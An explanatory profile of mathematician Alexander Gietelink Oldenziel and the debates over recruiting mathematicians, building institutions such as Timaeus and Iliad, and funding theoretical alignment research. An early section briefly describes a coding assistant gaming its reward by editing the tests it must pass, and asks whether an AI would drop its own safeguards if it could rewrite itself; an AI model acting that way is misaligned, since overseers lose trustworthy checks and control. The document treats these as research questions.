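# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel on recruiting mathematicians, building institutions and funding theory for AI alignment

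## Who Gietelink Oldenziel is and why the field seemed short of people

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is a researcher and organiser in theoretical AI alignment, the mathematical and conceptual side of the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Gietelink Oldenziel is a mathematician by background and directs Iliad, a nonprofit that runs courses, fellowships and conferences for people entering this work. Gietelink Oldenziel has argued for years that the field uses far too little of the world's scientific talent, writing on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research first appears.

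Little of this argument is in formal papers. According to Gietelink Oldenziel's profile page, most of the writing is in two running collections of "short-forms", brief notes that LessWrong users post under a single heading. Recent full posts concern NATO's military edge, the number of AI agents now running unattended, and what economists get wrong about AI. The comments are more mathematical and discuss category theory, information theory as a tool for looking inside neural networks, and "imprecise" probability, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The author index entry headed *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel* lists two academic papers, both with co-authors, from 2024 and 2025.

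The organisations' own announcements document these roles:

- **October 2023:** strategy and outreach at Timaeus, a new research organisation, which described Gietelink Oldenziel as a doctoral student at University College London.
- **June 2024:** co-author, with Nora Ammann, of the announcement of ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment in Berkeley, as Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024), in *Announcing ILIAD*, record.
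- **August 2026:** executive director of Iliad, which began in May 2025 and by then had some 15 to 20 full-time staff.

### What the research areas study

The career guide *AI safety technical research career review* defines the alignment problem as finding a technical way to prevent misalignment, in which AI systems act on goals their makers did not intend. For example, if a company rewards a coding assistant whenever the software it writes passes a set of tests, the assistant may learn to write good software, but it may also learn to edit the tests.

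An experimenter would give a current model the chance to edit the tests and count how often it does. A theorist would ask what it is about learning from rewards that produces the habit, and would try to prove under which conditions a learner of any design avoids it. The experiment gives an answer within days, about one model. The theorem may take years, but if its assumptions hold it also covers systems that nobody has built yet. (That "if" is where most of the arguments about theoretical work start.)

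Agent foundations is conceptual and formal work on what agency, goals and intelligent behaviour are. The LessWrong essay *Agent foundations* distinguishes it from science and mathematics, the two disciplines it resembles. A scientist normally starts from an observed phenomenon and looks for a theory that predicts it, while a mathematician can derive theorems from axioms that reflect nothing in the world. People in agent foundations want theorems that apply to the world, but the machines they want to describe cannot yet be observed.

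One question in the area is whether an AI system would keep its own safeguards if it could rewrite itself. A "quantilizer", for example, picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the things an ordinary person in its place might do, instead of choosing the action with the highest score. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it would be from that person, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. That bound is worth little if the system would turn itself into an all-out maximiser as soon as it could. In a comment, Gietelink Oldenziel said that quantilizers can be "reflectively stable", which roughly means that they would choose to stay as they are, and pointed to forthcoming work by the researcher Alex Appel.

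The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, a theory of models whose different parameter settings can give the same behaviour. Neural networks are like this, and so is a smaller model that predicts *y* as *a* × *b* × *x*. If *x* has no effect on *y*, every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is equally right, so the best settings form two crossing lines on a graph of *a* against *b*.

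Classical theory assumes a single best point. With *n* observations and *d* parameters, its penalty for complexity is about (*d*/2) log *n*, which for this model is log *n*. Watanabe replaced *d*/2 with the learning coefficient, which measures how much room there is around the best settings. Here it equals 1/2, so the leading part of the penalty is half as large, and the model is simpler than its parameter count suggests.

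The same reasoning might explain why networks with enormous numbers of parameters do not simply memorise their training data. Gietelink Oldenziel has said without hedging that classical theory wrongly predicts they will, and that singular learning theory is the correct way to understand why they don't. Timaeus, which set out to apply the theory, was more careful in its first progress report. Its researchers were at first unsure whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a useful scale, or whether its predictions held for realistic models.

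Computational mechanics studies how much of the past an observer must remember to predict the future as well as possible. For example, a source might emit 0s and 1s by tossing a coin, except that a 0 always follows a 1. An observer needs to remember only the last symbol, because every possible past falls into one of two classes, those that end in a 1 and those that don't. Researchers look for the smallest such set of classes and the rules for moving between them. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a 2024 paper that Gietelink Oldenziel co-wrote, applies the idea to transformers, the networks behind language models. The team trained small networks to predict the next symbol from sources of this general kind. Inside the networks they found a representation of what an ideal observer would believe about the source's hidden state, although nobody had trained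 the networks to keep one.

### The complaint of January 2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dominated agent foundations for most of the 2010s. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley whose best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A LessWrong post, *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, set out why newcomers found it hard to join in. Its replies mention an application deadline of 23 January and conversations from late 2021, so the exchange dates from January 2022.

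In the post, Chris Leong compared trying safety research on machine-learning models with trying agent foundations. Someone who tried the first could follow a degree, apply for scholarships, publish papers and, if the research didn't work out, take the skills to a well-paid job in industry. Agent foundations had no doctoral route, no peer review that a beginner could use as a credential, and apparently no internship at MIRI. Leong estimated that a newcomer needed savings to live on for 3 to 12 months, and would come away from a failed attempt with little that an employer wanted. This was odd because funding for AI safety seemed abundant, and MIRI had not bothered to hold a fundraiser that year. MIRI (2025) later explained that, thanks to support it received in 2020 and 2021, it had not needed a fundraiser for six years.

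Gietelink Oldenziel described himself as "strongly on the Agent Foundations train" and was puzzled that so little happened outside MIRI when people kept hearing of "almost limitless financial resources". He cited an AI safety session at a recent EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which had about 12 tables, each with its own topic. Almost all were full of people discussing subjects such as "prosaic" alignment, which deals with systems built by roughly present-day methods, but the agent foundations table had two people.

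According to Gietelink Oldenziel, MIRI had done most of the interesting research and employed many of the smartest people, but it was insular, and "the world is very very big". People there had shown little interest when Gietelink Oldenziel suggested they set up something like a doctoral apprenticeship. Even a long-term, in-person course on the research MIRI had already published would, on this view, have helped a great deal, as would contact with academics who were studying similar mathematics under other names.

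Leong asked why MIRI had not been interested. Gietelink Oldenziel said he was guessing, but he described MIRI's atmosphere as somewhat anti-academic. Its staff may have felt that they had the smartest people anyway and should hire only an elite with a proven record, or that teaching others would take too much time. Alternatively, the organisation may have just lacked the energy. He also knew several people who wanted to work on agent foundations but could not find a way to contribute, which felt "a bit like a waste of talent".

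A nearly empty table at one conference is thin evidence. People may have been unable to get into the subject, or they may have looked at it and preferred something else. Nobody in the thread counted how many capable people had tried and given up.

One commenter thought the post had the causes backwards. Agent foundations is "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers have no agreed concepts, methods or standards for judging work. Nobody can write the textbook because nobody knows what should be in it. The commenter said MIRI had already run internships and workshops, which had produced few new theorists. On this view, a newcomer's struggle to find a path was representative of the job itself, and a pipeline that removed the struggle would select the wrong people.

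The post's author conceded part of this but replied that several of the obstacles selected for something else, such as having savings or happening to live near San Francisco. That seems right, and it separates two problems that the thread tends to treat as one. Stipends and a place to meet can remove the obstacles unrelated to ability, but they do not teach anyone to invent a new framework. The commenter who raised the problem knew of nobody who had taught that at scale. The only track record on this second problem in the discussion was MIRI's, which was discouraging and reported second-hand.

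The field's isolation also hurt the research. In another exchange, Gietelink Oldenziel and the researcher David Reber discussed finite factored sets, a theory of cause and effect from MIRI's Scott Garrabrant. Reber pointed out that many academics were already asking the question behind it, how to study causes when nobody has specified the variables in advance, and that posts about the theory never mentioned them. Gietelink Oldenziel had skimmed the survey that Reber recommended and doubted that it covered the same material. Reber agreed that the frameworks were different, but his objection was that people who do not know a literature are unlikely to improve on it.

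### MIRI leaves the field

Gietelink Oldenziel's guesses about MIRI's lack of interest left out one reason. According to a history that MIRI published in January 2024, agent foundations became its main focus in 2013, but a more engineering-heavy programme took priority from 2017 to 2020. By 2022, Gietelink Oldenziel was urging MIRI to found a school for agent foundations, which had not been its priority for about five years.

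When MIRI announced Malo Bourgon as its new chief executive, it said technical research was no longer its top priority, and in January 2024 it put policy and public communication first. That June it announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that such work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders praised the team's work as "stellar". They had considered giving the team a new direction, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

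Abram Demski (2024) described it in harsher terms in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Demski had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision process and then on grant and job applications, and after more than a month out of work had still not secured funding. At least one experienced researcher therefore had trouble finding the almost limitless money of 2022.

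MIRI now campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In December 2025 it described having a communications team, a governance team and "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, close to its usual budget, so it had moved money to other work. Its fundraiser, the first in six years, had a target of $6 million. It raised just over $1.8 million from supporters and secured all the matching funds on offer. Recent items on MIRI's updates page are about a news channel on AI, Chinese statements on AI governance, and free copies of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

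Gietelink Oldenziel no longer disputes that time is short. An older comment by Gietelink Oldenziel records a modest bet on slower progress with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, with $1,000 paid at once against $1,100 plus inflation to be paid back if there is no artificial general intelligence in 2030. In September 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel published *Superintelligence this Christmas*, which treats the date in its title as plausible if the race between AI developers continues. Soares and Yudkowsky concluded from short timelines that theory would come too late. Iliad's staff see the same timelines as a reason to hurry, and are training more theorists, faster.

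This makes sense only if new people can produce something useful within a few years, which depends a good deal on who they are. Students are plentiful and cheap to support. Established mathematicians and physicists have skills that take decades to acquire, but they would have to give up their existing careers. New people also need somewhere to work. MIRI has closed its team, and Gietelink Oldenziel observed in 2022 that many academics regard the subject as silly. Somebody also has to pay them, and if even specialists disagree about which work is good, it is hard to see how a funder who doesn't know the mathematics should choose.

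## The case for recruiting mathematicians and senior academics

People on LessWrong have often asked why nobody gives Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and perhaps the best-known living mathematician, a million dollars to work on alignment. Another version of the idea would pay $10 million for one year. In these discussions, Tao's name usually stands for people who are exceptionally good at mathematics and have never worked on AI safety. One of the fuller arguments about the idea took place in 2021, in the comments on a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

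In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that almost everyone in AI alignment avoided the hard problems because people prefer projects that they know will end in a publishable paper. He thought more money would just produce more low-quality work. He considered the researcher Paul Christiano one of the few exceptions, because Christiano was at least trying to come up with foundational ideas, even though Yudkowsky thought those ideas were all wrong. Yudkowsky said that with ten more researchers like Christiano, "something might go right".

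### The argument about Terence Tao

A sceptic in the comments thought mathematics was the wrong field to recruit from. They argued that the scarce skill is using existing knowledge to build a mental model that predicts well in an unfamiliar domain, whereas mathematicians explore a domain that is already known. Political forecasting in times of upheaval seemed closer to that skill, and the sceptic would have been keener on Tao if he had done it as a hobby. They added that the people with interesting ideas about alignment tended to be curious about philosophy and big questions, and had often made good remarks about several fields as amateurs.

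An advocate of recruiting replied that it is hard to predict who will make progress, but that getting the greatest mathematicians to work on the research was an obvious bet because it lies very close to existing mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics. The advocate argued that the most famous mathematicians earned their fame by opening up new domains, whereas forecasters mostly aggregate data and expert opinion, and too much creativity may even hurt them. The advocate also thought that people on LessWrong underrated how much conventional academics know outside their subject, and overrated the link between holding odd beliefs and solving technical problems. Programmers talk of colleagues who are ten times as productive as the rest, and the advocate guessed that some of the best mathematicians might easily be more than 1,000 times as productive as the average researcher.

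The case depends heavily on that last multiple. Suppose a star mathematician's ability has a one in a hundred chance of carrying over to alignment. If the multiple is 1,000, the recruit is worth ten average researchers in expectation. If it is ten, the recruit is worth a tenth of an average researcher, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The advocate gave no source for the figure and admitted that it depends on how one measures.

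The sceptic accepted that mathematicians differ enormously in ability, but thought that people differ just as much in the skill that alignment needs. The sceptic also gave up the claim that mathematicians only explore known ground, and now allowed that a gift for inventing new kinds of mathematics might be "quite highly correlated" with being a great alignment researcher. The remaining doubt was about people who have spent a whole career on pure mathematics, since they may no longer be able to redirect that gift, and older people change their minds less. The sceptic called age a real crux and had not known Tao's before looking it up. (Tao was 46.)

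Another commenter pointed to an article in which Tao works out the mathematics of sailing into the wind, and someone replied that building models of messy phenomena like this was one of the main skills they wanted in conceptual alignment research. In a separate discussion, somebody suggested that Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, would be a better choice than Tao because he had built his career on developing frameworks for areas of mathematics that had no settled one. Christiano, Yudkowsky's own example, was a Putnam Fellow, one of the top finishers in North America's main mathematics competition for undergraduates. These cases make it hard to argue that mathematical talent and the talent alignment needs are unrelated. They do not show how often the two occur together, because nobody had a list of mathematicians who tried alignment and made no progress.

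The two sides never agreed about evaluating newcomers. The sceptic wanted a trial project before anyone committed serious money, and warned that judging the results and mentoring the newcomer would take up competent researchers' time. The advocate found it "absolutely laughable" that a group of safety researchers might recruit Tao and then decide that he did not fit, when the field was in its infancy and its members disagreed about the right approach. The sceptic answered that English professors could tell whether Tao had any talent for writing. But alignment researchers have nothing like English professors' long tradition of judging prose. The sceptic's point about researchers' time is stronger, and the events of 2026 support it.

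Hardly any of the premises on either side were supported by data. Nobody had measured how well mathematical ability predicts success in alignment, how steeply the ability to change fields declines with age, or how reliable a trial would be. It was also unknown what top mathematicians would do if offered $10 million, since apparently nobody had made the offer. A later commenter observed that Tao had begun to comment on AI unprompted, but mostly on what current systems can do.

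### Reverse MATS

Gietelink Oldenziel made a similar case for recruiting in a LessWrong dialogue with Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott, which an index of posts under his name dates to 30 November 2023. He thought that promising young people were wasting much of their energy redoing existing work, and wanted the field to back many small groups that would each build up highly specific knowledge over long periods. MacDermott wanted more people for a simpler reason. He thought that few person-hours had gone into a mathematical theory of agency, so there was little evidence that such a theory was impossible, and that a small fraction of a large and varied group might find something fundamental.

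MacDermott proposed turning MATS around, an idea the two had talked over the day before. In MATS, a mentoring programme, established alignment researchers supervise newcomers. Senior academics in other fields are unlikely to sign up for anything like it, and many have no idea that their subject might bear on alignment. At the same time, plenty of junior people have read the alignment literature but lack a mentor. Under MacDermott's plan, which the three ended up calling Reverse MATS, organisers would match the two groups:

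1. They pick an experienced researcher in a field that might be relevant, such as complexity science or information theory, and approach that person individually.
2. They send a junior person who knows alignment to work there, perhaps as a research assistant.
3. The pair look for a connection between the two subjects.
4. If they find one, they develop it into a new research agenda.

The junior partner mainly helps by catching errors a busy newcomer would make. For example, a physicist might design a whole programme on the assumption that a trained system's goal is whatever its training rewarded. Anyone who has read much about alignment knows this can be false, but someone thinking from first principles might work for a year before discovering it.

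Ammann agreed that the field was missing these senior people, but doubted that efforts to reach them should rely mainly on juniors. Ammann questioned how senior scholars would hear of the scheme and why they would join. Ammann thought open applications would not be enough, and favoured workshops, conferences and personal networks where experts could see how their knowledge applied. MacDermott also expected cold approaches to be difficult, and thought the easiest recruits would be people who worked in an obviously related area or already had some interest in alignment. MacDermott thought both had been true of Dan Murfet, who works on singular learning theory. For everyone else, MacDermott knew of no introduction that made a common-sense case for research on agency and looked respectable enough for an academic to build a project on.

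Ammann also worried about recruits who become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and lose sight of AI risk. One reader disagreed and wanted more people who simply puzzle about agency. Nobody yet knows which concepts are the right ones, the reader argued, and a fixed list of alignment problems would make everyone think alike. Shannon, Darwin and Faraday had all done open-ended exploration before they had a theory. Another reader compared the field with climate science, whose researchers may enter it to reduce the harm from climate change but spend their days trying to understand the climate. This seems a workable compromise for someone who occasionally checks whether the work still matters to AI. A senior academic with an established reputation for something else has less reason to check, which is a point in favour of MacDermott's assistant.

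### Three tests and a theory of persuasion

In the same dialogue, Gietelink Oldenziel listed three things to look for in a recruit. The person should care about alignment itself. Those who don't may leave to make AI more capable, or use "alignment" as a label for whatever they already wanted to study. The recruit should also believe in theory, which means thinking that alignment is a deep technical problem and that experiments alone cannot guarantee safety. Finally, they should have "swallowed the bitter lesson", a reference to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods using a lot of computing power keep beating clever hand-built ones. This rules out researchers who dismiss large language models or take no interest in how deep learning works in practice.

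None of Gietelink Oldenziel's tests measures ability. The advocate of 2021 wanted the greatest mathematicians whatever they thought about AI, but many of them would fail at least one of the tests. Requiring a belief in theory also excludes people who think technical alignment is too hard and governance is the answer, and he allowed that they may be right. In *All of Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Comments + Replies*, he agrees that theoretical insight into agency and intelligence has a real chance of making AI more capable. A brilliant recruit who did not care about safety could therefore do more harm than a mediocre one, which is a clear reason to require that recruits care about alignment.

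He was surprised that so many of the people who reject the bitter lesson work in AI and machine-learning departments. One reader found this natural, because someone may have spent a career improving scores on a language problem with ingenious methods, only for GPT-4 to do better with a three-sentence prompt. The reader compared this with mathematicians' dislike of the proof of the four colour theorem, in which a computer checked a huge number of cases, and asked people to imagine the same thing happening to hundreds of important problems.

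"You don't convince academics with money. You convince them with ideas," Gietelink Oldenziel said. Academics have spent many years sharpening particular mental skills. They will work on a problem if it looks tractable, fruitful and interesting, and above all if the methods they already have seem likely to work on it. His claim contradicts the million-dollar proposals, but has no more evidence behind it. It is plausible for people with secure posts who chose research over better-paid work, but less so for the mathematicians who have since joined AI companies, unless ideas drew them there.

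MacDermott had suggested an introductory course on agent foundations, and Gietelink Oldenziel used Euclid to explain what it should achieve. Euclid's system of proofs built up from axioms has almost no practical application, yet Descartes, Newton, Kant and Benjamin Franklin all said it was decisive for their thinking. Gietelink Oldenziel thought this was because it gave them a working example of theoretical progress. They could see what it was like to prove something, to reason about idealised objects, and to build one result on another until they reached something surprising. A course on agent foundations could do the same for academics who suspect that conceptual work on alignment has no real substance.

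The analogy sets a high standard for the field, since Euclid's readers already had his theorems in front of them. Gietelink Oldenziel did not say which results in agent foundations would make a comparable impression. One reader thought non-Euclidean geometry was a better comparison. In this view, agent foundations studies a strange world where agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist, and studying it turns out to shed light on decisions in ours. Another reader objected that plenty of work in the field makes no such assumptions.

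The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who was disappointed that the three had discussed mentoring and the nature of research but not a single technical problem. The commenter argued that any effort to build a field depends on whether its problems are important and tractable, and called hoping for new people to bring totally new ideas "a level of helplessness that I think is unwarranted". The commenter suggested starting from a list of problems. One example was how to define goals of limited scope, which people have all the time (someone who wants a cup of coffee does not want to secure the world's coffee supply) but which nobody knows how to specify for a machine. Another was whether agents with incomplete preferences, which cannot rank every pair of outcomes, would be capable and also willing to accept correction. One could then ask which problems most need, for example, a neuroscientist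 or a specialist in category theory.

One of the participants agreed, explaining that LessWrong had only just introduced its dialogue feature and that the three had wanted to try it, but had mostly concluded that it was not worth the effort. The participant was open to a second dialogue along the lines the commenter proposed, but *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel* lists none among the posts of the following sixteen months. The three had said at the start that they would take the value of the field as given, but the criticism still applies to Gietelink Oldenziel's own account of persuasion, because an academic cannot judge whether their methods would work on a problem until somebody tells them what the problem is.

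### Mathematicians looking for something to do

By 2026 AI was changing mathematics in something like the way the reader had asked people to imagine. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post by an academic mathematician, describes colleagues distressed that amateurs can now get a career-making proof by asking a chatbot. Senior researchers are leaving for AI companies. A year earlier, colleagues stared in disbelief when the author tried to explain the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Now they stare and then ask what they should do. The author relies almost entirely on private conversations, which are better evidence of the mood in one circle than of how many researchers are leaving.

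The author's main concern was that top mathematicians were joining OpenAI without having thought about catastrophic risk for even five minutes. Persuading a good share of them not to go seemed much easier than directing them to useful technical work, and the author called recruiting them to alignment "much more of a stretch goal". By raising the subject when it came up and recommending the book, the author had persuaded about 20 people they knew that the chance of disaster was above 5%. They were reluctant to try this with people they knew only slightly, because the conversations need trust and sometimes some forcefulness. One commenter doubted that telling people what not to do works as well, and thought mathematicians would need a positive picture of how to help.

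The main dispute in the thread was whether there is anything for mathematicians to help with. One commenter thought many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. Agent foundations has relied since the beginning on theorems about arbitrary computer programs, which are difficult because programs are so complicated and varied. Other problems are not yet mathematics. For instance, some theorists want an account of "counterlogicals", statements about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists, so somebody has to decide on philosophical grounds what properties the account should have before a mathematician can begin. TsviBT, a researcher who had been away from the subject for a couple of years, thought it infeasible to direct people to the parts that matter and preferred that they work on enhancing human intelligence.

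One commenter was building a public collection of open problems in eight research agendas. It ran to more than 100 pages, which Claude and GPT had generated during the writing of a survey for mathematicians. This meets the demand for named problems, although a well-posed problem can still have no bearing on safety. Commenters also recommended the Alignment Research Center, Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, the mathematical work of the British funding agency ARIA, and Resolution, a nonprofit alignment research organisation launched that year. Another commenter asked whether the older strategy of turning alignment into neat puzzles had ever attracted a mathematician who would otherwise have stayed away, or produced obviously useful work, and nobody in the thread gave an example.

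A mathematician leaving a postdoctoral post for AI safety reported a different obstacle. Resolution's learning theory team had so many applicants that it had stopped taking applications, and its hiring managers were spending their time on less developed areas. This is one person's account of one team, but it matches the 2021 sceptic's prediction that the field could run short of people able to assess and supervise mathematicians before it ran short of mathematicians.

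### What AI provers leave for people to do

In the 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system without a proof that it will stay within safe limits. For a robot butler, this might be a proof that it will never leave the premises. Simple programs can check such proofs, and Omohundro expected AI to help find them. An early system could already prove 56% of the theorems in one large library, and he thought similar systems would soon prove anything a human mathematician could prove in a day. AI systems have since gone far beyond that.

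Yudkowsky had a different objection, which better provers do not remove. He asked, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" A theorem can bound the rounding errors inside a neural network, but people were worried about what the system is trying to do, and nobody knew how to state that in terms of the enormous tables of numbers that make up the network. Until someone works that out, a machine that can prove any theorem put to it is of limited help with this problem.

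The argument for recruiting mathematicians has always relied on two abilities, proving things and finding the right things to prove. AI makes the ability to prove things much less scarce, and if the factor of 1,000 came from that ability, an ordinary researcher with a good model now has some of it too. The advocate's better argument was about people who invent new domains. One commenter in the 2026 thread thought the breakthroughs so far had come from strong professionals who knew which results were important enough to ask for, and that competent people still had an advantage.

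It is less clear how long this will last. A contributor to *Mo Putera's Shortform* suggested that "original" mathematics should mean mathematics with new concepts in it, and it is debatable whether AI meets that standard. The key to its work on Erdős problem 1196 was the von Mangoldt function, which equals log *p* for any positive power of a prime *p* and 0 for every other number. Its values over the divisors of *n* add up to log *n*. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. Number theorists have known this for more than a century, so the concept was old, but the AI found a new use for it. That use looked odd and unmotivated, and it got around difficulties in the usual approach. A commenter in the 2026 thread also cited tests in which models invented their own languages to solve hard problems, although the set-up had partly forced them to.

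AI has already made mathematicians easier to recruit, however it affects their value. In 2021 the sceptic doubted that people would give up a lifetime of pure mathematics, but some mathematicians are now asking where to go. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and left academia to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He is about the closest yet to the recruit that people on LessWrong had hoped for.

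## Universities, independent work and small organisations

Tsimerman moved from a university to a company. Whether other theorists should leave academia depends partly on where new science usually comes from. In the comments on one of his short posts, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that most scientific progress follows conventional academic routes, and that LessWrong readers are too fond of the plucky outsider whom everyone ignores for decades. He expects future progress to come mostly from smart young people at prestigious universities and research labs, in fields with good feedback or a long record of success, such as physics, chemistry and medicine.

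A critic replied that the most important science happens disproportionately outside academia. Einstein had no academic post in 1905, when he published his most famous papers, and later said he couldn't have written them if he had. Darwin worked out natural selection mostly on his own, and Carnot did the same with the theory of heat engines. The critic thought these three had arguably started whole fields, and that gatekeeping at prestigious universities makes original thought harder.

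One reply was that hardly any academic posts existed in Darwin's and Carnot's time, and they were still rare in Einstein's. Almost everyone was an outsider then, including the people who founded fields. When asked for examples since the Second World War, participants in the thread named only Claude Shannon, who worked at Bell Labs. By contrast, Gödel, Church and Turing, who founded the theory of computation, were all in academia.

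Both claims could be true. If 2% of scientists worked outside the usual institutions and made 10% of the discoveries that start new fields, insiders would still make 90% of those discoveries, but each outsider would be more than five times as likely as an insider to make one. Nobody in the thread had the real percentages, and they can't be worked out from a list of famous names because it omits the outsiders who found nothing.

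Gietelink Oldenziel's prediction is also about fields with good feedback or a long record of success, and theoretical alignment research has neither. Shannon may be the most useful example for alignment theory. He worked outside academia but had a salary, colleagues and time.

### What each setting offers

Gietelink Oldenziel prefers many small, long-lived groups, which leaves open who should employ them. A university can probably give them the most time, because a tenured mathematician has a secure salary, doctoral students and wide freedom to choose problems. But students have to find a supervisor who takes their subject seriously.

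In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) collected the complaints that academics and alignment researchers make about each other. Some academics say that alignment research is sloppy and reinvents old results. Some alignment researchers find academia slow, incremental, too impressed by credentials and unable to abandon failed approaches. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel saw "substantial truth" in many of these complaints.

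Independent researchers can post a result on the day they have it and get comments within hours. But nobody has to mentor them, and they are paid only if they win a grant. Small organisations provide colleagues and a wage, but can run out of money within months. They also need somebody to lead them. When Timaeus launched, the mathematician Daniel Murfet wrote that he had plenty of experience leading an academic group, but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem".

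### Timaeus

Timaeus's founders wanted to use ideas from mathematics and the sciences to make fundamental advances in alignment. Its core team was Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel, and its research agenda came from Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne. Timaeus began with a grant of $142,000. The team thought that AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors, and planned to bring in established scientists through concrete projects. They acknowledged that this might speed up progress in AI capabilities, but argued that scientists were becoming interested anyway.

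The first project, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It draws on a trade-off in singular learning theory between the average error *L* in a region of parameter settings and that region's learning coefficient *λ*. With *n* observations, each region's score is roughly *nL* + *λ* log *n*, and the theory favours the region with the lowest score.

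Suppose a complex solution has an error 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a coefficient 5 higher. With 1,000 observations, it gains 10 points for accuracy and loses about 35 for complexity, so the simple solution is preferred. With 10,000, it gains 100 and loses about 46, so the complex solution is preferred. The switch happens at around 4,200 observations. Timaeus's researchers hoped to find switches like this, called phase transitions, in real training, and eventually to detect dangerous abilities as they form.

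A commenter asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions happen outside toy models. A network's error often falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but this can have causes other than phase transitions. Someone from the project conceded that nobody had established it yet, but thought that people could be "reasonably confident".

Timaeus reported on its first four months in February 2024. Researchers could now estimate the learning coefficient accurately in networks with up to 100 million parameters, although these were "linear" networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. The largest language transformer tested had 3 million parameters. Training did fall into distinct stages, some of them previously hidden. The stages were not always fast, so the team began to call them "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology.

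It is hard to say how much of this needed a new organisation. The report listed four papers, each with at least one author from Melbourne, and the first two were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus launched. Timaeus's own contribution was clearer in the software its staff released for using the methods, the talks they gave at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and the week-long conference they held in Oxford with academics from four countries.

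By then Timaeus had six people. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety, had money until October and lacked senior researchers who could lead projects. In another appeal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for enough money to extend its funding from six months to about a year. Such short-term funding is an awkward way to pay for expertise that is supposed to take many years to build.

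In its review of 2024, Timaeus said it had confirmed the theory's basic predictions about how networks learn. It had not yet shown that the methods would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that they would make AI safer.

Murfet later gave up a tenured post to direct Timaeus's research. In 2026, Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden helped found Resolution with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Gietelink Oldenziel, who was running Iliad, is not listed as a founder. By then Timaeus had applied its methods to models with a billion or more parameters.

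Resolution's founders think that no small theory group has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. They also expect small nonprofits to struggle to afford the engineering that automated research needs, or the security that AI companies may require before sharing their best models. Separate groups also exchange ideas slowly. If they do so every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they have about six chances to learn from each other. Resolution therefore aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

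Resolution's founders want to keep what they think makes small teams succeed, including a clear focus, opinionated leaders and little time spent coordinating. Research directors will have substantial freedom over topics and hiring, but all will report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK institute. This concentrates risk more than the many small groups Gietelink Oldenziel asked for in 2023 would, because a mistake at the top could affect every team. Resolution has no current plans to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit they may recruit experienced researchers whom new groups need.

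Simplex, a small group that applies computational mechanics to neural networks, has a similar origin to Timaeus. In October 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel wrote in *Simplex vs Timaeus: Round One* that both groups do "fundamental science" with mathematics inherited from a "bearded ur-figure", Sumio Watanabe for Timaeus and the physicist James Crutchfield for Simplex. One of Simplex's two founders told Astera, a science funder, that they began with the smallest test they could think of and that it worked better than they had hoped.

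In both cases the mathematics was decades old and the founders had access to someone who knew it deeply. This suggests that a new group needs a mature theory to start from, and a grant cannot quickly produce one. The evidence is limited, since these are only two examples and they were picked because they worked.

### The ILIAD conferences

The first ILIAD conference took place at Lighthaven in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel planned it as an "unconference", at which participants propose and lead their own sessions. It also had organised tracks on singular learning theory, computational mechanics, agent foundations, the use of causal models to study AI agents' incentives, and how these subjects fit together. Tickets were free, about 120 people came, and the organisers received many more applications than they had places. Some of the people missing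 from the agent foundations table in 2022 may have lacked a suitable place to meet.

More than 100 people attended the 2025 conference, according to ILIAD's website. The advertised topics now included scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) and debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. In April, ILIAD's organisers forecast that 150 to 200 people would attend in August 2026.

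The organisers also tried to give the research a proper place to be published. The first *Proceedings of ILIAD* contained nine workshop papers and came out eight months after the 2024 conference, a delay that Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called "silly". The organisers had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good.

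For the next issue, ILIAD's editors wanted to complete reviews within two months and pay about $200 for a useful review, or $400 for an exceptional one. One reviewer of each accepted paper would also write the abstract they would have liked to read before starting the paper, to be published beside the original. At most journals, readers learn only that a paper was good enough to publish. A frank summary by a specialist would tell them much more, especially in a field that few people can judge.

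The editors preferred to leave out subjects that existing journals already review well, including almost all interpretability research. A joint announcement in March 2026 promised a full alignment journal, which Iliad was still developing in April.

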